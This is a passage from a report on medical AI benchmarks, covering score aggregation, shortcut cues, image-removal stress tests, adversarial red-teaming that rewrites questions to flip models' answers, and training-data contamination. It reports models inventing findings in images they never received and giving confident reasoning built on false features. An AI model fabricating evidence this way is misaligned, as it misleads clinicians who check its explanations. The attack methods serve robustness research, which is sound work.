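Both suites have to combine very different scores into one ranking. A plain average would treat a tenth of a point on billing codes as equal to a tenth of a point from a grader of notes. Both therefore rank models by win rate. For each benchmark *d*, the win rate of model *m* is the share of the other models that it beats, with a tie counting as half:

WR(*m*, *d*) = (models beaten + ½ × models tied) / (number of other models)

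MedHELM ranks models by their mean win rate over all 37 benchmarks. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini led with 0.66, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was last with 0.23. Win rates varied more than the models' average scores, which all lay between 0.68 and 0.77, because a win counts the same whether the margin is one point or thirty. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both averaged 0.71 but had win rates of 0.43 and 0.37. By 5 February 2026, GPT-5 was first on the public leaderboard with 0.703 and o4-mini second with 0.697, according to the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2026).

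Medmarks weights each benchmark by the logarithm of its number of items. Its Spanish exam has 12,800 questions and its smallest multiple-choice set has 100, so the exam counts about twice as much. Weighting by the number of items would make it count 128 times as much. Medmarks' win rates are oddly close together, with 0.66 for the best configuration and 0.32 for Gemma 3 4B, one of the weakest models. A model that small should have won far less often if Warner and colleagues had compared whole-benchmark scores, as their formula specifies. Counting wins question by question, with two correct answers treated as a tie, would produce a narrow range like this one.

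An invented example shows how much the choice of method matters. Three models take five tests, the last two on safety. The lowest acceptable score on each test is 0.50.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Visit notes | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Replies to patients | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Spotting dangerous drug combinations | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
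| Recognising emergencies | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| **Average** | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

A and B have the same average, yet B fails both safety tests and A passes everything. Other ways of combining the same scores put one or the other ahead:

| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Weighted by items (1,000 exam questions, 100 items in each other test) | 0.71 | 0.85 |
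| Weighted by the logarithm of items | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Safety tests count three times | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Win rate, A and B only | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Win rate, with C included | 0.70 | 0.60 |

In the last two rows, adding C moves A from second place to first. C loses to A on all five tests but beats B on the two safety tests, so adding it helps A more than B. A model's win rate can therefore change when the other models in the ranking change, even if the model itself doesn't. Alibaba's Qwen3 235B had an open-ended win rate of 0.587 in an earlier release, Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks*, which had 20 benchmarks and 46 models. In the May 2026 version it has 0.516. For the same reason, GPT-5's 0.703 on MedHELM isn't comparable with DeepSeek R1's 0.66, which was measured against an earlier set of models.

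Every scoring formula implies a judgment about how bad each kind of failure is. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* uses explicit weights, deducting 7 points for missing a serious case and 1 point for escalating a harmless one. A clinician can dispute that ratio more easily than weights that follow from the size of the datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 73.5, but the data don't show that it is better than GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

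### Med Evidence Bench and its three levels

Med Evidence Bench, published in November 2026, is a multi-level benchmark. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, wanted to know whether a model that can recall a guideline can also use it for a patient. Physicians wrote 1,536 items in Chinese, on three levels:

| Level | Items | What the model receives | Range of scores |
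|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a named guideline | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardized scenarios | 852 | A stated clinical question and only the facts needed to answer it | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | A complete laboratory report, with little background and no stated problem | 0.182–0.447 |

The scores come from ten systems. Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence are medical products. The others are GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, Spark X2 and two versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

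The first level tests what Miller's pyramid calls "knows", and the second tests "knows how". The third is closer to practice because the model has to identify the problem before solving it, but it is still a written test and doesn't test "shows how".

The main measure is the Evidence Trace Score. Each item has a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet, and most items also have a list of dangerous errors. If *P* is the number of points that an answer earns on item *i*, and *D* the number available, then

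ETS = Σ *gᵢPᵢ* / Σ *Dᵢ*

where *g* is 0 if the answer contains any of the listed errors and 1 otherwise. Suppose that two items are worth 10 points each. A model earns 8 on the first, and 9 on the second, where it also misuses a diagnostic threshold. Its score is 8/20, or 0.40, and without the safety rule it would have been 0.85. Unlike an average, this score doesn't let a well-written answer make up for a dangerous mistake in the same case. Good answers to other cases can still make up for it.

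For the real-world scenarios, Zhao and colleagues also scored six stages of reasoning separately. One of their cases concerns the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease. The following version uses invented figures: the patient is 60, with an AST of 60, an ALT of 64 (both are liver enzymes) and a platelet count of 150. A standard index of scarring, FIB-4, is

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT) = (60 × 60) / (150 × 8) = 3.0

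| Stage | What a good answer does in this case | Mean score of the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify information | Points out the raised enzymes | 0.770 |
| Calculate | Works out that FIB-4 is 3.0 | 0.392 |
| Match evidence | States that values above 2.67 mean high risk, and names the guideline | 0.165 |
| Apply evidence | Concludes that this patient is at high risk | 0.366 |
| Recommend | Proposes a scan of liver stiffness or a referral | 0.160 |
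| Avoid critical errors | Doesn't treat a scan that nobody has done as normal | 0.955 |

The first stage is the easiest partly because the report prints the normal range beside each result, which makes abnormal values easy to spot. Matching evidence is harder, but the low score exaggerates the difficulty because answers had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, to earn the points, while the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could apply the right threshold, reach the right conclusion and still lose the points for not citing anything. Consistent with this, all ten models scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a citation lets a doctor check the advice, but they accept that the score partly measures whether a model cites sources without being asked.

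They offer no similar explanation for the low score on recommendations. The wording of the prompt could be part of it, because a model asked to interpret a report may stop once it has done so. A recommendation also depends on the earlier stages, since someone who never calculates FIB-4 has little reason to suggest a liver scan. Rerunning the items with a prompt that asks for sources and next steps would show how much of the shortfall is a lack of ability.

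The fall in scores from level to level is just as hard to interpret. The first level is multiple choice and the other two are not. The levels also cover different clinical content, and the third level's scoring criteria include things that the second level doesn't test. Johri and colleagues' comparison, which kept the cases the same, avoids these problems. Med Evidence Bench also has no human baseline.

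A single ranking hides large differences between levels. OpenEvidence ranked seventh on the standardized scenarios and first on the real-world ones, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from second to seventh. The rank correlation between these two levels across the ten systems was 0.19, but with so few systems the interval is wide, from −0.51 to 0.73.

Whether medical products look better than general models may also depend on the benchmark. Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence took the first two places overall on Med Evidence Bench. In the *Nature Medicine* study of June 2026, general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat OpenEvidence on all three tests. On open-ended health conversations, OpenAI's model scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The two studies differ in tasks, language and rival models,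 so they don't contradict each other.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Most medical benchmarks are in English or Chinese. Medmarks includes Spanish exams but uses their English versions. Harvard Medical School's *BRIDGE* has 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages, and its leaderboard had 107 models by April 2026. The eCream Project's *ECREAM-LLM Leaderboard* offers every task in six languages, including Slovak, Slovenian, Polish and Greek.

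The right answer to a clinical question can depend on where the patient lives, so translating a benchmark isn't enough to make it suitable for another country. Zhao and colleagues warn that a model that followed an equivalent international guideline may have received no credit on their benchmark. A European hospital that relied on the benchmark's scores could therefore underrate a model. MedHELM is biased toward American practice, since many of its private records come from one American health system.

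Five of MedHELM's 37 benchmarks cover administrative work. Three concern referrals and one concerns billing codes, so MedHELM does little to test jobs such as scheduling staff or writing to insurers. Medmarks has questions on diagnosis codes and some tasks in a mock record system, but nothing on scheduling or insurance.

Follow-up over time is mostly missing too. Med Evidence Bench presents one laboratory report and requires one answer, so a model gets no feedback on whether its advice worked. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that benchmarks for systems that act in several steps should assess the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. If only the diagnosis is scored, a model that orders twelve tests gets the same mark as one that orders two.

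Newer benchmarks include rare diseases, but usually in small numbers. In Med Evidence Bench, 432 of the 3,100 criteria for standardized scenarios relate to rare diseases. Its real-world scenarios cover 53 conditions with 365 items, about seven per condition. If each item were scored as right or wrong, a score of 50% on seven items would have a margin of error of 37 percentage points. The ten systems' low average on autoimmune diseases, 0.023, comes from only six items.

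### Breadth against depth

With a fixed budget, benchmark builders can cover more kinds of work or write better items for fewer kinds. MedHELM covers all 22 of its subcategories, but 15 of them contain a single benchmark, so any faults in that dataset affect the whole subcategory's score. In MIMIC-RRS, one of the note-writing sets, some reference answers included facts from the patient's record that the testers had not shown to the models. Bedi and colleagues found that removing the suspect answers did not change the rankings, which gives more reason to trust the order of the models than their scores.

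Med Evidence Bench is at the other extreme. It tests only guideline use and laboratory results, in one language and without images or conversation. Fourteen clinicians from seven hospitals worked on this narrow set of tasks, and every criterion that contains a medical claim is linked to a passage in a dated source. Readers can therefore look up the reason for a mark, and the builders can find the criteria that need revision when a guideline changes, although they haven't yet tried this. Other benchmarks, such as PsychiatryBench, cover one specialty in depth. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* has no taxonomy. Clinicians bring their own questions and choose the better of two answers, so the mix of tasks reflects what they want to know, but their preferences are not a reference standard.

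For choosing a model for a particular task, a benchmark that tests that task in depth is more useful than a broad one. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters would learn more from a few hundred carefully checked letters than from MedHELM's overall win rate, which combines letters with billing codes and exam questions. Broad suites are more useful when the hospital already uses a model and is considering it for a second task, because their separate task scores can show that a model that writes good letters is bad at billing.

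## Right answers reached through cues in the question

A shortcut is a cue that lets a model pick the right option without using the skill the question is meant to test. It may lie in the answer options, the wording of the vignette or the habits of exam writers. Shortcuts make a model look more capable than it is, even on a benchmark that covers exactly the work a hospital needs.

The warfarin question from the first section shows how answer options can lead a reader to the correct answer. Suppose someone saw only its four options. Two of them would raise the amount of warfarin in the blood, so the question is probably about a patient whose blood clots too slowly. Extra vitamin K would have the opposite effect, and a loss of platelets has little to do with warfarin. Of the two remaining options, slower breakdown in the liver is the more common cause of trouble with the drug. This reader would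 choose C, the correct answer, without knowing that the patient had taken an antibiotic.

Language models can also use cues in a test item to reach the right answer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment, not specific to medicine, in which models received only the answer options. They beat the baseline in 11 of 12 comparisons, by as much as 33 percentage points. Memorization could not fully explain the result, and the models sometimes seemed to infer the missing question.

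### How much guessing adds to a score

Even without a shortcut, a model that guesses will get some questions right. Suppose it knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among five options on the rest. Its expected score is

score = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 5

A score of 60% then means that *k* is 0.5, so the model knows half the answers and guesses another tenth correctly. With four options, as in the usual version of MedQA, 60% corresponds to knowing 47% of the answers. The correction is small for high scores. With four options, a score of 95% corresponds to knowing 93% of the answers.

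The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses at random among all the options, but a model can often rule some out. If it can eliminate two of the five options on every question it doesn't know, its guesses succeed a third of the time, and a score of 60% means that it knows only 40% of the answers. Shortcuts also make guesses more likely to succeed, but no formula can be used to calculate how much they add to the score. Researchers have to measure this by changing the questions and checking whether the score changes as it should.

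### Image questions without the images

In a 2025 preprint, a team at Microsoft Research described a series of such experiments, which it called stress tests. Two of the benchmarks it used consist of illustrated multiple-choice cases from medical journals, 1,141 from *JAMA* and 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The team gave models the cases with the images and then without them. It also picked out 175 NEJM cases that nobody should be able to answer without the image. On those, a model given only the text should score about 20%, the rate for random guessing.

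| Model | JAMA: with image / text only | NEJM: with image / text only | 175 items that need the image: with image / text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% / 82.9% | 80.9% / 67.6% | 66.3% / 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% / 74.9% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 67.4% / 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% / 82.7% | 80.9% / 67.0% | 61.7% / 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% / 78.4% | 75.9% / 66.5% | 58.9% / 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% / 68.9% | 66.9% / 37.3% | 46.3% / 3.4% |

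Three board-certified clinicians rated each benchmark on several scales and judged that most JAMA items could be answered from the text alone. A good physician would presumably also do well on them without seeing the images. A model can reasonably use the patient's history, but its JAMA score is then poor evidence that it can read an image.

Without the images, GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 items correctly (38%), while guessing would have yielded about 35 (20%). The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The models may have used cues in the wording or the options, or they may have seen some of the questions in training. The clinicians may also have overlooked clues in some of the texts.

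GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually declined to answer when the image was missing, as a radiologist would if a request came without a scan. It ranked last because the scoring rule gives no credit for declining. Training a model to do well under that rule would teach it to guess.

Text cues can be strong enough to put a model at the top of an image benchmark. For *MIRAGE* (2026), a preprint on how models handle missing images, researchers trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, after removing all the X-rays. According to The Decoder, this "super-guesser" had only 3 billion parameters and outperformed every leading model as well as the radiologists on the benchmark's test questions. Since it saw no X-rays, it must have learned which answers tend to go with which wording. This shows that the benchmark contains usable cues, but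 not that the leading models use them, since they had not been through the same training. However, The Decoder also reports that leading models reached up to 99% of their usual accuracy on medical image benchmarks from the text alone.

### Changing the wrong options

The Microsoft team next shuffled the answer options on the 175 items without changing the questions. This should make no difference to a model that knows the answer. With text only, GPT-5 fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, o3 from 37.7% to 31.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 37.1% to 33.1%, while o4-mini stayed at 33.7%. With the images, three of the four models improved slightly. The team concluded that the models had partly relied on the position of the answers. That may be right, but each drop amounts to between seven and eleven questions, and any one of them could be due to chance.

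Replacing the distractors had a much larger effect. The team swapped between one and four of the wrong options for other plausible ones and kept the right answer. GPT-5's results were typical of the leading models:

| Distractors replaced | GPT-5, text only | GPT-5, with image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| Four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

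With all four distractors replaced, the text-only score is exactly what random guessing would give. This counts against memorization as the main explanation for the original 37.7%, because a model that remembered the right answer could still have chosen it from the new options. The original advantage over guessing seems to have come from the original distractors.

It is surprising that new distractors made the questions 25 points easier in the right-hand column, but one explanation fits both columns. A journal editor who writes an image quiz looks for diseases that resemble the right answer in the picture. Some of them will fit the patient's history badly, so a reader without the picture can rule them out. If the replacements fitted the history well but looked nothing like the picture, text-only accuracy would fall to chance and accuracy with the image would rise, as happened. This explanation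 would mean that the models used the images a good deal and that the original options revealed part of the answer. The altered questions would also have been easier than the originals for anyone who could see the image, so the 90.9% would be no better a measure of GPT-5's skill than the 66.3%.

In another variant, the team replaced one distractor with the word "unknown", arguably the honest choice for a model with no image. Yet GPT-5's text-only accuracy rose from 37.7% to 42.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 45.7%, though o3's fell by about three points. The models may have treated "unknown" as an option to eliminate, since guessing among four options instead of five raises the success rate from 20% to 25%.

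### Swapped images and invented findings

A model that reads the image should change its answer when the image is replaced with one that supports a different option. The Microsoft team made this replacement in a further set of NEJM items and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the original images to 51.7% with the new ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.8% to 47.5%, o3 from 76.7% to 52.5%, and o4-mini from 71.7% to 37.5%. GPT-4o rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

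The team took the falls as evidence that the models rely on learned associations between images and answers and don't interpret the images robustly. But 51.7% is far above 20%, so GPT-5 must often have used the new image. The vignettes also still described the original patients. If the text describes a feverish child and the new image shows a disease of old age, a careful physician might also hesitate or suspect that the wrong image was attached. Without physicians' scores on the same mismatched items, it is hard to say how much of the 32-point fall comes from failing to interpret the images.

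The team also read the models' explanations and found that some correct answers came with faulty reasoning, such as a description of a feature that was not in the image. When a model misread the image at the start, its later reasoning tended to build on the mistake. Other explanations went through the regions of the image systematically without getting closer to the answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on the NEJM items for every model except o4-mini. *MIRAGE* reports a more extreme case of invented features, in which leading models wrote detailed descriptions, including signs of disease, of images they had not been given. A clinician who checks a model's answer by reading its explanation could therefore be reassured by findings that don't exist.

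### Taking away the right answer

In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in text-only exam questions with "none of the other answers". A model that reasons through the case should reject the remaining options and choose the new one. Performance should drop if the model had recognised the right answer mainly because it looked familiar. Dolan (2025) reports in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* that the results suggested models rely heavily on familiar answer patterns and may not reason through the clinical question.

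Lasik and colleagues tried the same substitution, along with three other changes, on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has more than 38,000 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, some of them in official English versions. They could alter 68% of the questions in at least one of these ways:

- **Multiple statements.** The original lists several statements and offers combinations, such as "1 and 3" or "2, 3 and 4". The altered version drops the combinations, and the model must name every true statement.
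- **Multiple answers.** The original has an option such as "answers C and D are correct". The altered version removes it, and the model must mark both C and D.
- **Answer substitution.** "None of the answers is correct" takes the place of the right answer.
- **Open-ended.** The model receives no options and writes its own answer, which another language model then marks.

The June 2026 study covers 21 small and medium-sized models, none of them a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B did best. On the questions suited to the first three changes, it averaged 77.3% before they were altered and 47.0% after. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67.1% to 22.9%, and MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, fell from 60.8% to 14.1%. On the open-ended questions, Qwen3.5-122B scored 63.1%.

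Random guessing explains only a small part of these falls. With five options, the guessing formula converts Qwen3.5-122B's score of 77.3% to 71.6% of answers known, so guessing accounts for at most about six of the 30 points. Some of the rest could come from losing the chance to eliminate options. A candidate who is certain that statement 2 is false can cross out every combination that contains it, and may reach the right answer without judging statement 4.

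But the altered task is also harder in itself, because a mistake about any one statement makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose that a model classifies each statement correctly 90% of the time, and that its errors are independent. It will get all five statements right in only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the questions. The model would therefore score much lower than on the original exam, even if it did not rely on shortcuts there and has a respectable knowledge of medicine.

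Answer substitution makes "none of the answers is correct" the right choice every time, so a model that always picked it would score 100%. MediPhi, a small medical model, improved its average on the altered Polish questions by 3.8 points, while its average on the English ones fell by 30.2. Lasik and colleagues traced the gain to its overuse of the "none" option. A fairer test would also include questions where "none" is available but wrong.

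Cues in the prompt can also lower scores. An earlier version of the Polish benchmark included a sample answer to show the format, and Lasik and colleagues found that models were biased towards the letter it used. They removed the sample and, where possible, restricted the output to valid answers. On the original questions, the score of Meditron3-70B, a medical model, then rose from 16.8% to 55.8% and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.9% to 63.1%, while Qwen3.5-122B's score hardly changed. The earlier scores may have greatly understated the medical knowledge of Meditron3-70B and Qwen3.5-9B, which had ranked at the bottom.

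### Attacking an answer until it changes

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the alterations in advance. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026) used other language models to select them during the test. This is dynamic red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a system for failures and basing each new attempt on the system's previous answers. Developers therefore can't train a model on a fixed list of altered questions.

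Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 to mid-2025 on MedQA, and the median score was 86%. They then told the models that more than one option could be correct, so a model could no longer stop once it had found the most likely one. Each question still had only one right answer. The median fell only to 80%. Four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) stayed above 90%, while the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 fell by more than 35%.

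The main test gave each model 100 questions that it had already answered correctly. The attacking program had six tools and up to five rounds. It could add distractors, reverse the question (for example, by asking which treatment is *not* appropriate), add irrelevant narrative to the vignette, suggest a wrong conclusion or insert physiologically impossible details. It could also combine them. The median failure rate across the models was eventually 94%. The most resistant model, o4-mini, failed on 69%.

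That 94% doesn't mean that the models would score 6% on a reworded exam. An item counts as a failure if any one of the attacks succeeds, so the figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attack had a 43% chance of success, independently of the others, five attacks would succeed at least once in

1 − (1 − 0.43)⁵ = 0.94

or 94% of the items. Most models gave way within three rounds, which would imply a rate of about 61% per attack on the same assumption. This is close to what Pan and colleagues report for the single most effective tool, turning the question round, which succeeded 60% of the time on average. A model that gets 60% of inverted questions wrong after answering the originals correctly has a real weakness, and this figure is much easier to interpret than the 94%.

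The test includes only questions that a model first answered correctly, which exaggerates the failure rate a little further. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, which are likely to change when the model is asked the question again. The test also leaves out questions that a model first got wrong but might have got right in another form. Giving the models harmless rewordings five times would show how many answers change without any attack.

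The results were similar on 192 cases from HealthBench, where models write their own answers instead of choosing from options. The attacking program picked a criterion that the model had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and tried to make the model fail it. The six best models failed in 76% of cases on average. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score before the attacks, 42%, but resisted them no better than the other five. Answer options therefore can't be the only source of the problem, since a misleading sentence can also change advice that a model writes itself.

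### Whether the altered questions are fair

Defenders of the original scores can argue that a model using background probabilities is doing what physicians do. Before looking at a scan, a radiologist knows that some diagnoses are more likely than others in a 70-year-old smoker. If one of the five options is the correct diagnosis for 45% of such patients, a model that always chooses it will score 45% without seeing any image, so a text-only score above chance does not prove that the model cheated.

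The reply is sound only if the probabilities are those of real patients. Journals often publish unusual cases, and exam writers favour instructive diseases. A model that has learned that a certain phrase usually signals a rare disease in exam questions may overdiagnose that disease in a clinic, where most patients with the same complaint have something common. The cues that the super-guesser learned from ReXVQA might be useless in another hospital. And a radiologist given only the history would say that the scan was missing, whereas the models in *MIRAGE* described scans they had never received.

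Another objection is that altered questions are harder or stranger than real ones. This is a good objection to exact-match scoring on the Polish exams and to the mismatched images, and it could apply to inverted questions too, since people also misread "not". It doesn't apply to the text-only test on the 175 items, because the images are missing and the expected score is known in advance. The other tests need a human baseline. If physicians lost five points on the altered Polish questions, where Qwen3.5-122B lost 30, the change of format could not explain most of the model's drop. Lasik and colleagues didn't test physicians this way, but the physicians who checked answers to the open-ended questions discarded 167 of 1,200 samples because the question was invalid. Some of the "wrong" answers addressed a sensible reading of the question that the original options would have ruled out.

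Some alterations to the questions may also be unlike anything that happens in a clinic. Patients ramble and lab reports contain misplaced decimal points, but patients don't consult a doctor to ask which treatment would be inappropriate. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a scoping review from May 2026, found that only 58% of the studies it covered had involved experts. Misleading prompts, which put confusing or contradictory details into a plausible case, appeared in 49% of the studies, and prompts built to make the output unstable appeared in 39%. Misleading prompts are the better guide to what will go wrong in practice, though prompts built to make the output unstable are more relevant to a public chatbot, because some users will try to manipulate it.

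The objection that the tested models are old has strengthened more over time than any other. GPT-5 is the newest model in the Microsoft tests, Pan and colleagues' models are from mid-2025 or earlier, and none of these studies includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. Stronger models may lose less when questions are altered. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the 9B model kept 34% of its original score on the altered Polish questions (falling from 64.4% to 21.9%), the 35B model kept 54% and the 122B model kept 61%. The altered questions also separate these models better, with a gap of 25 points between the smallest and the largest, compared with 13 on the original questions.

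If newer models do resist these alterations, their exam scores will be more trustworthy than GPT-5's. But most JAMA items will still be answerable without the image, so a high score on them will still be weak evidence that a model can read one. Benchmark builders could easily address this by publishing a text-only score next to the usual one. On the 175 items, GPT-5 scored 37.7% with text alone and 66.3% with the images, so reporting both would show that the images added about 29 points.

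## Test questions in the training data

The MedQA questions came from public websites, and developers train language models on text from much of the web. A model may therefore get a question right because its training data included that question and its answer. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes test questions, their answers or their source texts. Contamination is hard to detect because the makers of most leading models don't publish what they trained on.

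### Four kinds of contamination

Some kinds of contamination make a score misleading and others don't. The table uses the warfarin question from the first section as an example.

| What the training data contain | Example | What the score overstates |
|---|---|---|
| The item with its answer | The vignette about the 67-year-old woman, followed by "C" | Accuracy on new questions |
| A paraphrase | A student's account of the same case in a study forum | Accuracy on new questions |
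| The source text | A textbook chapter on drugs that interact with warfarin | Usually nothing |
| Similar questions, used in later tuning | Thousands of other licensing questions | Skill outside this style of exam |

Test questions often seem to leak without their answers, which does less damage than leaking both. Lasik and colleagues searched the web for questions from the autumn 2023 edition of Poland's final medical exam. Of the 194 pages they retrieved, 169 contained the question or an equivalent one, but only 36 also gave the right answer. Many of the others seem to have been paid study sites that hide the answers from visitors. For the specialist exam, which fewer people take, none of the top search results gave both the question and the answer.

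Developers can delete exact copies of test items from their training data. But *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that paraphrases, discussions, fragments of solutions and synthetic data may remain and point to the answer. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many reworded test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, although its developers had tried hard to filter out duplicates. In controlled experiments, training on reworded items raised accuracy on MuSR, a general reasoning benchmark, by up to 22 points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. Training on a realistic number of reworded items also raised accuracy on items from the same benchmark that had not leaked in any form. These benchmarks aren't medical, so the effect in medicine could be larger or smaller.

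Training a model on medical textbooks is fair because the knowledge carries over to other patients. A model that has learned how trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole affects warfarin can use this for anyone who takes both drugs, while memorizing the answer "C" helps with only one exam question. Published case reports, such as those in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, are an exception when a benchmark's items come from them, because the reports contain the diagnoses and a model may recall these without working them out.

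The effect of later tuning is harder to judge. MedQA includes training questions, and developers are allowed to tune models on them. A model may learn some medicine from these questions, but it may also learn how examiners phrase questions and which wrong answers they tend to include. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends reporting a control benchmark from the same field. If tuning adds ten points on MedQA and none on another medical test, most of the gain probably comes from exam technique.

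### How much a leak adds to a score

Suppose that a share *s* of the items leaked, and that a model answers these with accuracy *a* and the rest with accuracy *u*. Its score is

score = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*u*

If a share *s* = 20% of the test items leaked into the training data, and the model gets *a* = 95% of those right and *u* = 70% of the others, its score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75. If the leaked items are no easier than the rest, the leak added *s*(*a* − *u*) = 0.05, or five percentage points.

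A much smaller leak can change a ranking. Suppose two models would score 70.0% and 70.4% on unseen questions. If 2% of the test questions were in the weaker model's training data and it answered 95% of those correctly, its score would rise to 70.5% and it would move ahead. An equal leak to both models would leave the order unchanged.

Leaked questions add less to a high score, because the model would have answered most of them correctly anyway. If 20% of the questions leaked, a model that would otherwise score 94% could gain at most 1.2 points. But the gaps between high-scoring models are also smaller. The four best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study answered between 1,196 and 1,205 of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly, so ten more correct answers would have moved the fourth-placed model into first place. That model missed about 6% of the questions, so a random leak of about 165 questions,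 or 13% of the test, would be enough to add those ten answers.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find contamination is to search the training data for long strings of words that also appear in the benchmark. This requires access to the data, and it misses paraphrases and translations.

Searching for similar items instead of identical ones can produce false alarms. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) compared the images in several medical benchmarks with 1.85 million figures from published articles, a collection that developers often use for training. In SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images, one image-comparison model found an extremely close match for 19.8% of the images, and a stricter model found one for 4.2%. The researchers then checked all 20 images that the stricter model had flagged.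 Nearly all the matches showed the same kind of scan from the same angle but in a different patient, and at most one might have been a copy.

### Asking the model to complete an item

Researchers who can't see the training data can give a model part of an item and ask for the rest. *MedFact* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese medical texts, did this with the first half of each text. The continuations shared almost no wording with the originals for any model, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paper concluded that the benchmark was new to the models. This is reasonable evidence against word-for-word memorization, but a model may have learned the answer to a question it can't recite.

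A model can also pass a completion test without having memorized the question, by working out the missing part. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed models only the answer options of 2,576 exam questions and asked them to write the question. Another language model judged whether the result matched the original. In September 2026, Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and the weakest model on 9.3%. As the warfarin question showed, the options alone can reveal much of what a question is about. On average, the accepted reconstructions contained only 18.5% of the words in the original question, with rare words counting for more, so few of the reconstructions can have been recitations.

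All twelve models in the main comparison did better on the questions they could reconstruct, with an average accuracy of 88.4% against 81.0% on the others. If leaked questions caused this whole difference, the formula above implies that they added about 0.27 × 7.4, or two points, to a leading model's score. The true figure could be lower, because easy questions are probably easier both to answer and to reconstruct, or higher, because some of the questions that a model failed to reconstruct may also have leaked. Two points is small relative to a score of 90% but larger than the gap between the leading models.

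Familiarity with the test questions doesn't seem to explain why large models beat small ones. In all six pairs of models from the same company, the larger model could reconstruct a smaller share of the questions that only it got right than of its other questions.

### Comparing original and reworded items

A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text. Text from its training data tends to get a higher probability than a rewording with the same meaning, so if the original version of a test question gets a much higher probability than a reworded one, this suggests that the question was in the training data. The method requires access to the probabilities, which many companies don't provide. It can also falsely suggest a leak if the rewording is clumsy, because a model assigns a higher probability to fluent text even if the text is new to it.

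The Data Contamination Quiz works without probabilities. A language model rewrites each question in several ways, and the model under test has to pick out the original. The share it gets right, after a correction for guessing and for any preference for certain positions, gives an estimated range of contamination. Lasik and colleagues used this quiz on 200 questions from each of three editions of the Polish final exams for doctors and dentists (figures rounded):

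| Model | 2015 exams | 2020 exams | 2026 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 19% | 14–18% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 9–10% | 6% | 10–11% |
| MedGemma 27B | 7–16% | 3–12% | 5–10% |
| Meditron3-70B | 10% | 11–13% | 11–13% |

The 2026 exams were too recent to be in the training data, so the figures in the last column must be errors of the method. The 2015 figures are about the same size, so they are not evidence of a leak. With errors this large, the method could also miss a real leak of a few percent. The quiz also tests only whether the models know the questions, which are easier to find online than the answers.

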